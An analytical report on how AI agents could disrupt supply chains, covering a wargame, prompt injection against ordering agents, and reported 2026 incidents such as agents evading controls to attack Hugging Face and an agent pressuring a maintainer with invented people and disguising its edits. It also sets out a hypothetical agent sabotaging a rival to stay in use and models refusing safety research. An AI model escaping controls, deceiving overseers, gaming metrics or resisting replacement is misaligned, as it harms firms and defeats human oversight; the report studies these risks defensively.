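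The game was set in the summer of 2027, during a crisis over Taiwan. China wanted to delay the movement of American forces, which depend on civilian ports, railways and haulage firms. Each side divided a limited number of counters among ten areas. Five were traditional targets: ports, maritime awareness, freight rail, airports and roads. The others were login credentials, misinformation, sensor manipulation, logistics optimisation and prompt injection. A side won an area if it had at least three more counters there than its opponent.

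In the first move, the American players spread their defences across the old and new areas. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days, while rail and aviation kept working. CSIS argues that even a short delay could matter when Washington had to decide how to respond, because congestion at a few terminals can hold up trucks, trains and warehouses inland.

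The American players then protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed. Red Kraken attacked the ports again and also targeted logistics software and the IT services that connect shippers, carriers and terminals. In the third move, it switched from stopping the movement of goods to corrupting the information people use to direct them, by attacking undefended AI software that forecasts demand, schedules cargo and assigns scarce transport capacity.

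The rules explain much of this pattern. If each side has 30 counters and the defender puts six on each of the five traditional targets, the attacker can win the other five with three counters each and still have enough left to win the ports with nine. Any attacker that can see or predict the defender's choices will tend to target whatever the defender has neglected. Red Kraken made its moves in response to the American ones and had a second AI agent to help predict them.

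To complete Cooling Tower, a model had to make every step work, but Red Kraken only had to assign enough counters to the ports for the game to treat them as disrupted. It did not have to get into a terminal's computers or avoid its security staff, as a real attacker would. The exercise therefore tested whether an AI could spread its effort sensibly and adapt to an opponent, but not whether it could carry out the attacks.

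The agent did adapt, at least over three moves. But CSIS describes only one game, with no human attacker in the same position for comparison. A simple rule of attacking wherever the defence had been weakest might have done as well. Nobody knows what Beijing would do in 2027, so it is hard to accept CSIS's conclusion that the game showed how effectively an agent can mimic Beijing. The game is better evidence about the American players, who protected ports and rail hubs before the software those hubs depend on. Many companies would probably do the same. CSIS's recommendations include protecting that software and preparing to work without it.

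### From one site to several firms

Each of the strongest results involved only a single site. Mythos Preview reached a simulated control system, Booz Allen's models moved a real robotic arm with human approval, and the Astra models took over a fairly well-protected office network. None of these models had to damage several firms at once while people at those firms tried to stop them.

Stopping several chosen firms at once is much harder. Suppose an attacker wants to stop both of the drinks maker's bottle suppliers, and an AI has a 30% chance of success at each, the rate from Cooling Tower. If the two attempts are independent, both succeed 9% of the time. With five firms, the chance that all the attempts succeed falls to about 1 in 400.

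The attacker must also stay hidden at the first firm while it works on the last. If each of five firms had a 5% chance per day of discovering the intruder, its chance of staying hidden at all five for ten days would be only about 8%. The 5% figure is invented, and real rates would vary enormously between firms, but the example shows why an attacker that succeeds at one site can't easily carry out a coordinated attack.

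An attacker that doesn't care which firms it stops has a much easier task. At Zero Energy's median price for GPT-6.2 Astra, a hundred attempts would cost about $17,000, and about thirty would work if the success rate were 30%. That could be very expensive for the thirty firms. But these attacks would be less likely to set off a large cascade, since stopping random combinations of firms in Ecuador's tax records rarely did much more harm than stopping the same firms separately.

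Shared software weakens this protection. If both bottle suppliers use the same scheduling program, a method that works on one may well work on the other, and the chance of stopping both could rise from 9% towards 30%. A hostile agent on a logistics platform that both firms use would already have access to both.

That agent would need little skill at breaking in, so a firm can learn almost nothing from the cyber ranges about how much harm it could do. People also told the AI to attack in every test described here, whereas AISI has separately reported simulations in which GPT-6 Astra attacked suppliers without authorisation. A more relevant test would give an AI ordinary logins at several simulated firms whose staff were trying to catch it, and count how many deliveries failed before the staff caught it.

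## How an AI could come to act against its owner

In the cyber ranges and in Booz Allen's laboratory, people told the AI to attack. An ordering agent at a drinks maker gets no such instruction, but it could still come to act against the firm in three ways. An outsider could misuse it, it could pursue a goal the firm had set by harmful means, or it could have an aim of its own that conflicts with the owner's. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in its safety plans for GPT-6 Astra, between malicious use by people and unauthorised action by the model itself. The distinction matters to defenders because better passwords help against outsiders but not against an agent that already has a login.

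### Misuse by an outsider

An outsider first has to gain some influence over the firm's agent. The agent then acts with the permissions its owner gave it, the firm's systems accept the action because the login is valid, and the damage grows until somebody notices.

Stolen credentials give an attacker the most direct influence over an AI system. A thief with the buyer's login can tell the ordering agent to cancel tomorrow's bottles, and the agent is working as intended when it obeys. The same is true when an agent acts on false data. If a hacked traffic service reports that the road to the supermarket's depot is closed, the route planner may hold back a day's deliveries, which would be the right decision if the report were true.

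A compromised vendor is harder for the firm to detect because the break-in happens at another company. Whoever hosts or maintains an agent can usually change its instructions, so an intruder at the vendor might be able to change the instructions of every customer's agent. Contractors can be a weak point even for a model that its maker restricts to approved users. *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents, records that unauthorised users reached the model through a third-party contractor. The entry's summary is AI-generated and mentions no sabotage.

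### Prompt injection in logistics

An AI agent that reads suppliers' messages and can also place orders or dispatch vehicles may act on instructions from people who have no authority over it. A language model receives its owner's instructions and the supplier's email as text in the same stream. A human buyer who finds an order to cancel the week's collections in a stranger's email knows that strangers can't give such orders. The agent has to work out from the text who has authority over it, and it sometimes gets this wrong. If it accepts the stranger's order, its permissions allow it to cancel the collections.

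The ability to read email and the ability to act are each much less dangerous alone. If the agent could read email but not act, a poisoned message would produce a misleading summary for the buyer. If it could act but read only the firm's own records, an outsider would have to break in to change what it read. Logistics tends to require both abilities, because firms often change orders in response to outside news, such as a late ship or a new delivery slot. The drinks maker could stop its agent from reading email, but someone would then have to type in every supplier's news, which is much of the work the firm bought the agent to avoid.

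Security specialists call a program a "confused deputy" if someone without authority tricks it into using its authority for them. *SOK* points out that firms frequently give agents broad permissions and long-lived logins so that their tasks don't fail, which gives a tricked agent more authority to misuse. A malicious message can also have lasting effects, because many agents keep a memory of earlier work. In one experiment that the survey cites, attempts to plant malicious records in an agent's memory succeeded 76.8% of the time on average. If the drinks maker's agent stored a false note about which supplier was reliable, it might still be placing bad orders months after someone had deleted the email.

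*SOK* gives the example of an agent that books business travel and trusts a blog's claim about a hotel discount. An agent that orders goods is in much the same position, but the argument about logistics is based on this similarity, not on a known attack on a freight company's agent.

There is better evidence that outsiders want to use AI in attacks and can do so. Homeland Security News Wire's *AI-enabled Intrusions* (2025) describes a September 2025 campaign in which Anthropic says a Chinese state-sponsored group used its coding agent against technology firms and government agencies. People did as little as 10 to 20% of the work. Anthropic expressed high confidence in this account but did not reveal how it had detected the campaign or traced it to China. The attackers supplied the AI themselves, so the case is little evidence of how easily they could have hijacked a victim's AI.

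A thief with the buyer's password can cancel the bottles without any AI, so the agent adds little risk when credentials are stolen. It does add the risk of prompt injection, which doesn't need a password. Models are becoming more resistant to prompt injection, though, and this is the stronger reason to doubt the threat. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more robust to it than GPT-5.6 Sol, and if this continues, the attack may become too unreliable to be worth trying.

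Attackers can repeat their attempts, though. If only one poisoned message in a thousand worked, an attacker who sent a hundred would have almost a 10% chance of success, assuming the attempts were independent and nobody blocked the sender. An AI that resists hidden instructions can still be misled by false data. The traffic report contains only a claim about a road, which the route planner can't check without a second source.

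### Harmful means to an assigned goal

Suppose the drinks maker tells its scheduling agent to reduce the share of deliveries that arrive late. The agent can't speed up the trucks, but it is allowed to cancel orders, and a cancelled order can't be late. So it cancels the orders most likely to arrive late. The share of late deliveries falls, but small shops at the end of the route run out of juice.

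No outsider took part, and the agent was pursuing the firm's own target. The harm required an incomplete goal, an obstacle on the intended path, and permission to take a worse path. The damage was a by-product, so this is closer to negligence than to sabotage. The distinction is less clear when an agent reaches its goal by damaging somebody else, as happened in several incidents in July 2026.

The largest incident began inside OpenAI, which was testing the hacking skills of several models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models were operating under reduced safeguards. They got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An unreleased OpenAI research model was the main cause.

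An independent investigation by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another were communicating through an unauthorised message board. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) adds that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face directly over six days, and that the board carried more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents were trying to work out how to get past a common hacking test, and they attacked a real company to get a better result. OpenAI describes their actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks.

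### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI's *Incident Report* describes another incident in the same month, during a test in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet against real people and organisations.

AISI had deliberately switched off the models' cyber classifiers, the filters that detect and block hacking. It had also given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the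 code, and AISI found no resulting harm but thought several of the attempts had only narrowly failed.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long effort by a single agent, so the number of runs with such actions, ten, is a better measure of how often agents misbehaved.

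AISI concluded that the agents were trying to finish the task. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, but agents with correct instructions acted the same way in other runs. OpenAI notes that the prompt identified the networks the agents could attack and some systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. A firm's instructions to a scheduling agent would have similar gaps. For example, the drinks maker would not think to forbid cancelling orders to improve the lateness figures until an agent had done it.

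AISI later examined whether Mythos 5 had merely mistaken real people for part of the exercise. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that researchers gave the model a summary of its work so far, edited to make clear that the target was a real person unconnected to the test. The model attacked as often as before. Sometimes it agreed that the attack would be harmful but carried on, and sometimes it wrongly concluded that the target was simulated. AISI calls this "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model's reasoning favours conclusions that let it continue the work.

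Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic replayed the incident from one point in the record, Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, while three other models did so in 0 to 13%. Much of the problem may therefore be specific to one model. A firm choosing between models would want figures like these before giving one control of its trucks.

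### The September simulation

AISI's next test suggested that newer models are not always safer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of simulated runs, GPT-6 Astra completed a software supply chain attack that nobody had requested, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5. AISI had again switched off the cyber classifiers. When it then rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated internet target.

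These rates count only completed attacks on a supplier, not failed attempts, so they depend on skill as well as willingness. GPT-5.5's zero could partly reflect weaker hacking skills.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The same mistake could happen at the drinks maker if its agent asked a buyer whether it could cancel a delivery and took an out-of-office message as approval.

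In OpenAI's own simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, however, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. Both this result and AISI's could be right if Astra behaves better in everyday work and worse when a hard task has no easy permitted solution. Most days at the drinks maker are everyday work, but a ten-day bottle shortage with a delivery target that the agent can't meet honestly looks more like AISI's test.

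### Would a working agent do this?

*UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) quotes an engineer, Waseem Ahmed, who objects that the testers in July had switched off the safety filters on purpose, and that models don't behave this way in production with their guardrails on. Anthropic's models were also running without their usual cyber safeguards in four incidents where they broke into real systems during security exercises. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is instructing the model to carry out a cyberattack.

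This is a good reason to doubt that a scheduling agent would hack a supplier, but it is less reassuring about harm through ordinary permissions. A cyber classifier looks for hacking, and an agent with permission to cancel purchase orders can do so without hacking anything. Anthropic also reports that in a business evaluation, its model Claude Fable 5 rationalised taking part in price-fixing, which it had earlier described as unethical. That was a commercial task with no instruction to attack anyone, and it is much closer to an ordering agent's routine work.

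One of Anthropic's four incidents resembles an everyday logistics error, in which two companies with the same name are confused. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company it had found was real, but assumed it was a legitimate target because it shared a name with the fictional company in the exercise. The model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. When Anthropic replayed parts of the run with added signs that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Clear information about what a model may access or change therefore seems to make such attacks less likely, at least with some models.

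### An aim of the AI's own

An agent with a conflicting aim would not need a badly chosen target or a hard task. The argument that an AI might sabotage its owner for this reason has five premises:

1. The AI has something that works like an aim, so that it steers towards some outcome whether or not anyone has asked for it.
2. That aim conflicts with what the owner wants, at least some of the time.
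3. Damaging the owner serves the aim better than doing the job well.
4. The AI can work this out and act on it without giving itself away.
5. Nobody stops it in time.

Current models clearly pursue outcomes that people assign to them. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. But the first premise requires an aim separate from the assigned task, and Anthropic found no evidence of such an aim in any of the four incidents.

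The second premise is plausible because developers train models largely by rewarding behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. One ordering agent might have learned to keep shelves full and another to look good in the weekly review. They would place identical orders until the review stopped counting full shelves. Developers can't easily check which agent they have built. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training for the source of the model's tendency to misread evidence in ways that favoured continuing, and found no single cause.

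For industrial sabotage, the third premise is probably the weakest. An ordering agent could better serve most aims it might have picked up by ordering well, because a firm that loses its supply of bottles will soon investigate and may switch the agent off. The premise is more plausible if the owner intends to do something that conflicts with the agent's aim. Suppose the drinks maker is trying out a rival scheduling program, and its current agent has somehow acquired an aim of staying in use. The agent would then have a reason to feed the rival false stock figures, and the trial's failure would look like the rival's fault.

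The agent could make its owner lose control of the company without wanting to run it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, people can lose control through disruption alone, even if the AI gains none. For example, a drinks maker that can't trust its stock figures can't reliably plan a week's production.

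The fourth premise depends partly on the AI's abilities. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses Claude Mythos Preview, covers relevant capabilities such as opaque reasoning and secret keeping. Evidence from the July incidents is mixed. The agent in AISI's test tried to disguise what it had done, but Anthropic says its models never tried to hide evidence in the four incidents it examined. The fifth premise depends more on the owner's defences than on the AI.

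### What the tests of sabotage found

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test for a conflicting aim. It tested whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI company, and found no confirmed case of sabotage. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 frequently refused safety-related tasks, citing concerns such as the direction of the research or their involvement in their own training.

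An open refusal is nearly the opposite of sabotage, because the owner learns of the disagreement at once. An agent that refused to order bottles would be a nuisance, but the buyer could order them by hand that morning. Still, such a refusal shows that a model can object to legitimate work for reasons its employer didn't give it, which slightly supports the second premise.

In other tests, models that behaved badly were mostly trying to complete the task they had been given. AISI announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, but a model that cheats on a test is still trying to get the score its testers asked for. The attack on Hugging Face also served an assigned task.

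A common objection to all such results is that contrived tests may not predict how a model behaves in real use. Tests could overstate or understate harmful behavior. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may do things it would avoid if it thought they were real, in which case AISI's 29.2% is too high. Anthropic found that its newer models took harmful actions in a replica of the Mythos 5 incident only after stating that the environment was simulated. But according to Transformer, AISI observed that models in earlier security incidents had said the same before acting against real systems. A model's statement that its environment is simulated is therefore poor evidence that it would behave well in a real factory.

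A model could also behave better in a test because it suspects it is being watched, in which case Souly and colleagues' clean result would understate the risk. AISI has shown that agents can learn a lot about where they are. In April 2026, it described an open-source agent that, from inside a sealed test environment, identified AISI by name and worked out who its human operator was.

Anthropic's pre-release tests gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as Mythos 5's, because the company had never tried an exercise that both mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model will behave in use is an open research problem. Somebody testing a logistics agent would have to guess which unusual combination of circumstances mattered, and a supply chain has far more such combinations than a security exercise.

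In none of the incidents that AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI investigated in July 2026 did an AI commit industrial sabotage in pursuit of its own aim. AI Incident Database's *Supply chains*, part of a public catalogue of harm involving AI, lists a case, but it is AISI's incident, in which the agents targeted software rather than goods or machines. These sources mostly cover AI developers and their testers, so a case in a factory could easily be missing from them. A plant would also find it hard to identify such a case. If its agent cancelled orders, the plant would have to show that the agent had an unwanted aim, but a faulty instruction or an intruder with a stolen login could have had the same effect.

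### How likely, how visible and how coordinated

Misuse by an outsider is probably the most likely of these possibilities, because it requires only a person with a motive and access to the agent. People already attack factories and freight companies for money or on behalf of governments. AI may make such attacks more common, but it is unclear by how much. Help Net Security notes that AISI's test of its hardened office network did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

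Harmful shortcuts by a firm's own agent may be more common than outside attacks if small ones count, such as cancelling orders to improve a statistic. Serious ones seem to require an unusual combination of a hard goal, broad access and weak supervision, and nobody has measured how often working agents operate under those conditions. Deliberate sabotage for an aim of the AI's own has the least evidence behind it, which makes it the least likely today. That estimate is also the least certain, because a model might recognise the tests meant to detect such an aim.

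An outsider who turns an AI agent against its owner usually leaves evidence that investigators know to look for, such as a strange login or a malicious email. Feeding the agent false data is the exception, because the agent's records show a sensible response to the data it received.

A well-meaning agent's logs often record its harmful shortcut, but somebody has to read them and understand what they mean. AISI contained its incident within an hour of the first alert, about three days after the behaviour began. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on 27 June, that staff traced it to agents using the message board, and that those on call decided the evaluation could continue. An internal team had noticed the board a month earlier. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 records missed a break-in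 from January 2026, which the company found only in August.

Monitoring an agent's reasoning can fail to catch harmful behaviour. Anthropic tested a new monitor that checks models' written reasoning for sabotage and recklessness, and found it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also accepted the model's claim that everything was simulated. Other monitors that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. An agent with a hidden aim would be even harder to catch from its reasoning, because it would have a reason to write an innocent explanation for every order.

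The easiest form of coordination to imagine is an outsider sending one malicious message to many firms that use the same model. *SOK* also warns of a "viral agent loop", in which one agent's output carries the malicious text into the next agent's input. Trading partners' agents would write to each other constantly, so a message that fooled the bottle supplier's agent could reach the drinks maker in a routine delivery notice. The attacker might never contact most of the firms in the chain directly.

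Agents can also coordinate without an attacker. The 1,200 agents at OpenAI did so, and in AISI's test, later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left for them. But those agents were all working on the same kind of problem. The drinks maker's agent is trying to buy bottles cheaply, while its supplier's agent is trying to sell them at a high price, so the two have less reason to help each other, except perhaps to fix prices at a third firm's expense. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the model worked alone.

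A hidden aim that conflicts with the owner's could in principle produce wider coordination than any other cause, because a model's copies would probably share the aim and competing firms often rent the same model. The firms' agents could then respond to the same event in the same harmful way without communicating, so investigators would find no messages between them.

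## Existing supply chain security practice

A firm that gives an AI agent write access probably already follows security rules for its sites, suppliers, networks and vehicles. These rules were written mostly with smugglers, thieves, hackers and careless suppliers in mind. Many would also hinder a hostile agent, though some only by luck.

### Goods and sites

ISO 28000 is an international standard for managing security. ISO (2022) says the current edition suits organisations of every type and size and includes aspects relevant to the supply chain. A firm that adopts it must identify threats to its goods and sites, decide how to respond to each, and check regularly that its measures work.

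Certification to ISO 28000 is voluntary. DNV, which sells such audits, says in *ISO 28000 Certification* that an independent auditor verifies that the firm's management system meets the requirements. Because the auditor is checking a process, the drinks maker could hold a valid certificate even if it has never listed its ordering agent as a threat.

Another certifier, DQS, counted more than 2,500 sites using the standard around the time of its 2022 revision, and noted that the revision added almost no new requirements. The count does not show whether these sites lose fewer goods than others.

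In customs partnership schemes such as the US Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (C-TPAT), companies accept extra security requirements in return for fewer cargo inspections or faster clearance. According to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, C-TPAT members must screen staff and business partners, control the seals on containers, put barriers around cargo and regularly test the security of their computer networks. Customs specialists vet each applicant's paperwork and later validate its practices.

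The scheme had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, and members accounted for over 51% of American imports by value in fiscal year 2023. According to GAO, about 480 members, or 4%, were involved in roughly 2,200 security incidents from 2020 to 2024. These incidents made up about 1% of all incidents in the cargo supply chain, and just under half of them involved drugs.

Members' shares of imports (half) and incidents (1%) are not a fair measure of whether the scheme works. Customs officers inspect members' cargo less, so they have fewer chances to find anything in it. Membership also goes to companies that customs already considers low-risk, and the data leave out incidents that members reported themselves. A fair test would require customs to inspect random samples of members' and non-members' cargo at the same rate.

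Enforcement was also inconsistent. Customs took no action against one member after an incident in 2021, and the member had dozens more incidents before it was suspended two years later. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *CTPAT enforcement needs improvement, report finds* (2026), a trade law firm's summary of the audit, adds that customs had not done the legally required annual reviews of the security criteria. Without these reviews, the criteria are unlikely to keep up with AI agents.

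Both instruments leave the security of a firm's own software largely to the firm. An intact seal shows that nobody opened the container on the way, but not whether the instruction to release it was legitimate, as the drug traffickers at Antwerp demonstrated.

### Suppliers and their code

The main US guidance on supplier security is SP 800-161, which NIST revised in 2022. A firm that follows it identifies the suppliers it depends on most, writes security terms into their contracts, checks where components came from and monitors the suppliers after signing. US federal agencies have to manage supplier risks, but private firms can ignore the guidance unless a customer requires it. Customers often check compliance with a questionnaire that the supplier fills in itself.

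A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists the parts inside a program, with their names, versions and suppliers. It is mainly used when someone discovers a flaw in a widely used part. If the drinks maker has an SBOM for its scheduling program, it can find out in minutes whether the program contains that part, rather than having to ask the vendor and wait.

Component lists work less well for AI. An entry can name the model and its version, but readers can't tell from that whether the model cancels orders to improve a statistic. If a cloud provider hosts the model, it may also change the model without sending the drinks maker new software, and the existing list would then be wrong.

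The EU's Cyber Resilience Act makes some of this compulsory for companies that sell hardware or software in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, they have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours. The other main duties start on 11 December 2027. Companies will then have to assess the security risks of a product, fix its vulnerabilities during a support period and draw up a component list that covers at least its top-level parts, though they won't have to publish the list.

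Manufacturers assess most products themselves, and independent bodies assess some of the riskier kinds. National authorities can order an unsafe product off the market. The Act puts no duties on the drinks maker as a user, although the company's controllers and scheduling program should become safer. The Act also concerns flaws that an attacker could exploit, and an agent that cancels deliveries with permissions its owner gave it may not have exploited any flaw.

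Attackers still get into industrial networks through suppliers despite these rules. Help Net Security reports that 30% of respondents to the SANS Institute's 2026 survey named supply chain compromise as an entry point into these networks, up from 21% a year earlier. The share naming compromised removable media, including the drives on which vendors deliver patches, rose from 15% to 24%.

The rise doesn't prove that supplier vetting fails. The respondents may have been different people in the two years, the sample size is missing, and respondents could evidently name more than one entry point, so 30% isn't the share of attacks that came through suppliers. Attacks might also have risen faster without the vetting. Still, almost a third of respondents named suppliers as an entry point after years of guidance on securing that route, and the other SANS survey that year found that most firms lack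 a fully working programme for such risks.

### Control systems

The IEC 62443 series is the main set of international standards for securing factory controls. The owner first divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with similar security needs, and identifies the conduits, which are the channels through which zones communicate. At the drinks maker, the juice heater and its controller could form one zone and the cold store another, with a conduit bringing in the production schedule. The owner then assesses the risk to each zone, sets a target security level and adds protections until the zone reaches it.

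Each of the four security levels describes a type of threat. Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse. Level 2 adds deliberate attackers with simple methods and general computer skills. Level 3 adds attackers with sophisticated methods, moderate resources and specific knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 adds attackers with the same methods and knowledge but extensive resources and strong motivation.

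An AI agent inside the firm doesn't fit this scale well. It may have a specialist's knowledge at almost no cost, and it doesn't need to break in. The scale is also based on industrial skill being scarce. If AI makes that skill easy to obtain, as Booz Allen's tests suggest, an owner who chose level 2 because they thought no expert would attack a drinks plant might have to reconsider.

IEC 62443 is voluntary unless a contract or a regulator requires it. Independent laboratories certify products and vendors' development processes against it, but a certified controller can still be installed in a plant with an insecure design. NIST's guide to OT security, SP 800-82, has no certification scheme. It recommends many of the same protections, including least privilege (giving each user only the access its job requires) and allowlisting (letting only approved programs run). Allowlisting is very good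 at stopping unknown malware, but it would let the scheduling agent run because the firm approved it.

IEC 62443 comes closer than most rules to checking the command itself. It requires control systems to validate inputs that affect the process, for example by rejecting a value outside the permitted range. At security level 4, systems must also support approval by two people for actions that could seriously affect the process. This would strongly protect against a rogue agent, but few owners are likely to aim for level 4 in a drinks plant. The standard also advises against dual approval where people need an immediate response, such as an emergency stop, so one user could probably still issue the stop command.

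Humphrey's *Cyber Digital Twin-Informed Zero Trust Architecture* gives some direct evidence that dividing a network works. It describes a project at the US Defense Logistics Agency, which supplies the American armed forces. "Zero trust" means that a system checks each connection instead of trusting everything inside the network. The team limited the controllers in a representative facility to the communication they needed. An adversary in a less important zone could then no longer reach the critical controllers or operator screens, and the older equipment kept working.

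The slides don't include the number of attacks the team tried or the attackers' skill level, and Humphrey calls a final assessment of the operational impact premature. The work covers only the first phase, and another 59 buildings and 1,500 devices are being considered for expansion. The evidence is modest, but unlike a count of certified plants, it bears on whether the protection held.

Humphrey also cites two figures from security vendors. Fortinet reported up to 93% fewer cyber incidents at organisations that had an integrated OT platform and separated their devices, compared with those on undivided networks. Dragos reported that organisations with mature monitoring contained ransomware in five days, against an industry average of 42. Both companies sell such products, and "up to 93%" presumably describes the best case. Firms that divide their networks carefully also tend to do other things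 well, which may explain part of the difference. These measures plausibly help, but the size of their effect is unknown.

Humphrey's advice on exceptions may matter most for AI. Old equipment often needs a connection that the policy would otherwise block, and he recommends documenting every such exception and treating it as a possible attack path. A cloud connection through which an AI writes setpoints is such an exception, and many firms in the SANS survey did not know whether they had one.

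### Trucks and ports

UN Regulation 155 covers the cybersecurity of road vehicles, including trucks. The manufacturer must run a system for managing cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including risks from suppliers, and must show that each vehicle type has suitable protections. A government approval authority checks both before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle. The manufacturer must then monitor attacks and report to the authority at least once a year. In the EU, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the categories it covers since July 2024.

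The regulation is stricter than a voluntary certificate because a manufacturer can't sell the vehicle without approval. But the United States doesn't belong to the agreement behind the regulation, so Aurora's American trucks don't need the approval. The regulation also covers the vehicle but not most of what the carrier does with it, so a hostile dispatch agent could still repeatedly send an approved truck to the wrong depot.

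The US Coast Guard's cybersecurity rule took effect in July 2025 and covers American-flagged ships and many port facilities. Operators must report cyber incidents, train their staff and appoint a cybersecurity officer. By July 2027 they must also assess their risks and send the Coast Guard a plan for approval. The plan must cover passwords, network separation, a list of approved software and monitoring of outside parties' remote connections.

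The list and the monitoring would help with AI, because an operator that records every remote connection is much less likely to overlook one that belongs to an AI vendor. But once the operator has added the vendor's agent to the approved list, the list does not limit which cargo the agent may delay or for how long.

### Duties under NIS2

NIS2 is the EU's general cybersecurity directive for important organisations. It covers 18 critical sectors, including energy, transport and health, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over cyber bill* (2026). Food production is another, so the drinks maker would normally fall under NIS2 if it had at least 50 staff or a turnover above €10 million.

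The firm would have to manage its cyber risks, including those from its direct suppliers. It would also have to control access to its systems and prepare to keep operating during an incident. Its managers must approve the measures and can be liable for failures. After a significant incident, the firm has 24 hours to send an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month to send a final report. National authorities supervise the most important firms even without signs of a breach, but for a food producer they would mostly step in after such signs appear.

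Those duties depend on national laws, which member states had to pass by 17 October 2024. In July 2026 the European Commission took Ireland, Spain, France and the Netherlands to the EU's top court because they still had not passed them, according to The Record's *EU takes member states to court over unimplemented cybersecurity law*. A drinks maker in one of those countries could therefore have had fewer duties than an identical one in a country that had passed its law. Counting all the firms within the directive's scope would overstate how many had these duties.

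The European Commission also proposed amendments in January 2026 and wanted political agreement by early 2027, after which member states would have a year to change their laws (Karniyevich, 2026, *New EU Cybersecurity Package*). Under the amendments, states could no longer add their own security measures where the Commission sets detailed ones. Mondaq's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission would also have to write guidance on the supply chain duties, which suppliers might welcome if they currently get a different questionnaire from every customer.

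A related proposal would create an EU framework for assessing suppliers of information technology in critical sectors. Help Net Security's *EU tightens cybersecurity rules for tech supply chains* (2026) reports that firms could also use voluntary certificates to show that they comply with EU rules. By October 2026, member states had agreed on a position on plans for simpler incident reporting, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). None of these proposals changes a firm's duties until it becomes law.

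### Which AI systems count as high-risk

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Their makers must manage risks, keep technical records, build in logging and human oversight, and make the systems accurate and secure. Firms that use these systems must keep the logs and have competent people oversee them.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A system already in use before the date that applies to it is largely exempt until its design changes significantly. New units of the same model can also be exempt, and the exemption could last a long time in factories that keep equipment for 15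 years.

The list of sensitive uses includes some infrastructure, but only under narrow conditions. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a summary of the Commission's draft guidelines by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions. The AI must be a safety component. It must help run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure or a utility that supplies water, gas, heat or power. The state must also have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. Warehouses, factories and freight platforms are not on the list, however important they are.

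Under the draft, an AI that adjusts traffic lights or recognises heavy loads on weak bridges and quaysides is high-risk, but one that only analyses traffic flow is not. The European Commission also excludes an AI that forecasts imbalances on a power grid, because the link to harm is indirect. It accepts that wrong forecasts could mislead market players, affect the grid's stability and disrupt supply. A saboteur could still use such a system to cause harm indirectly.

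The designation condition could also make the same AI high-risk in one country and not in another if some states designate critical entities late. In May 2026 the Commission took seven states, including France, Poland and Sweden, to court for not adopting the directive under which they make these designations, according to Forrester's *Brussels Takes Seven Member States To Court Over CER*.

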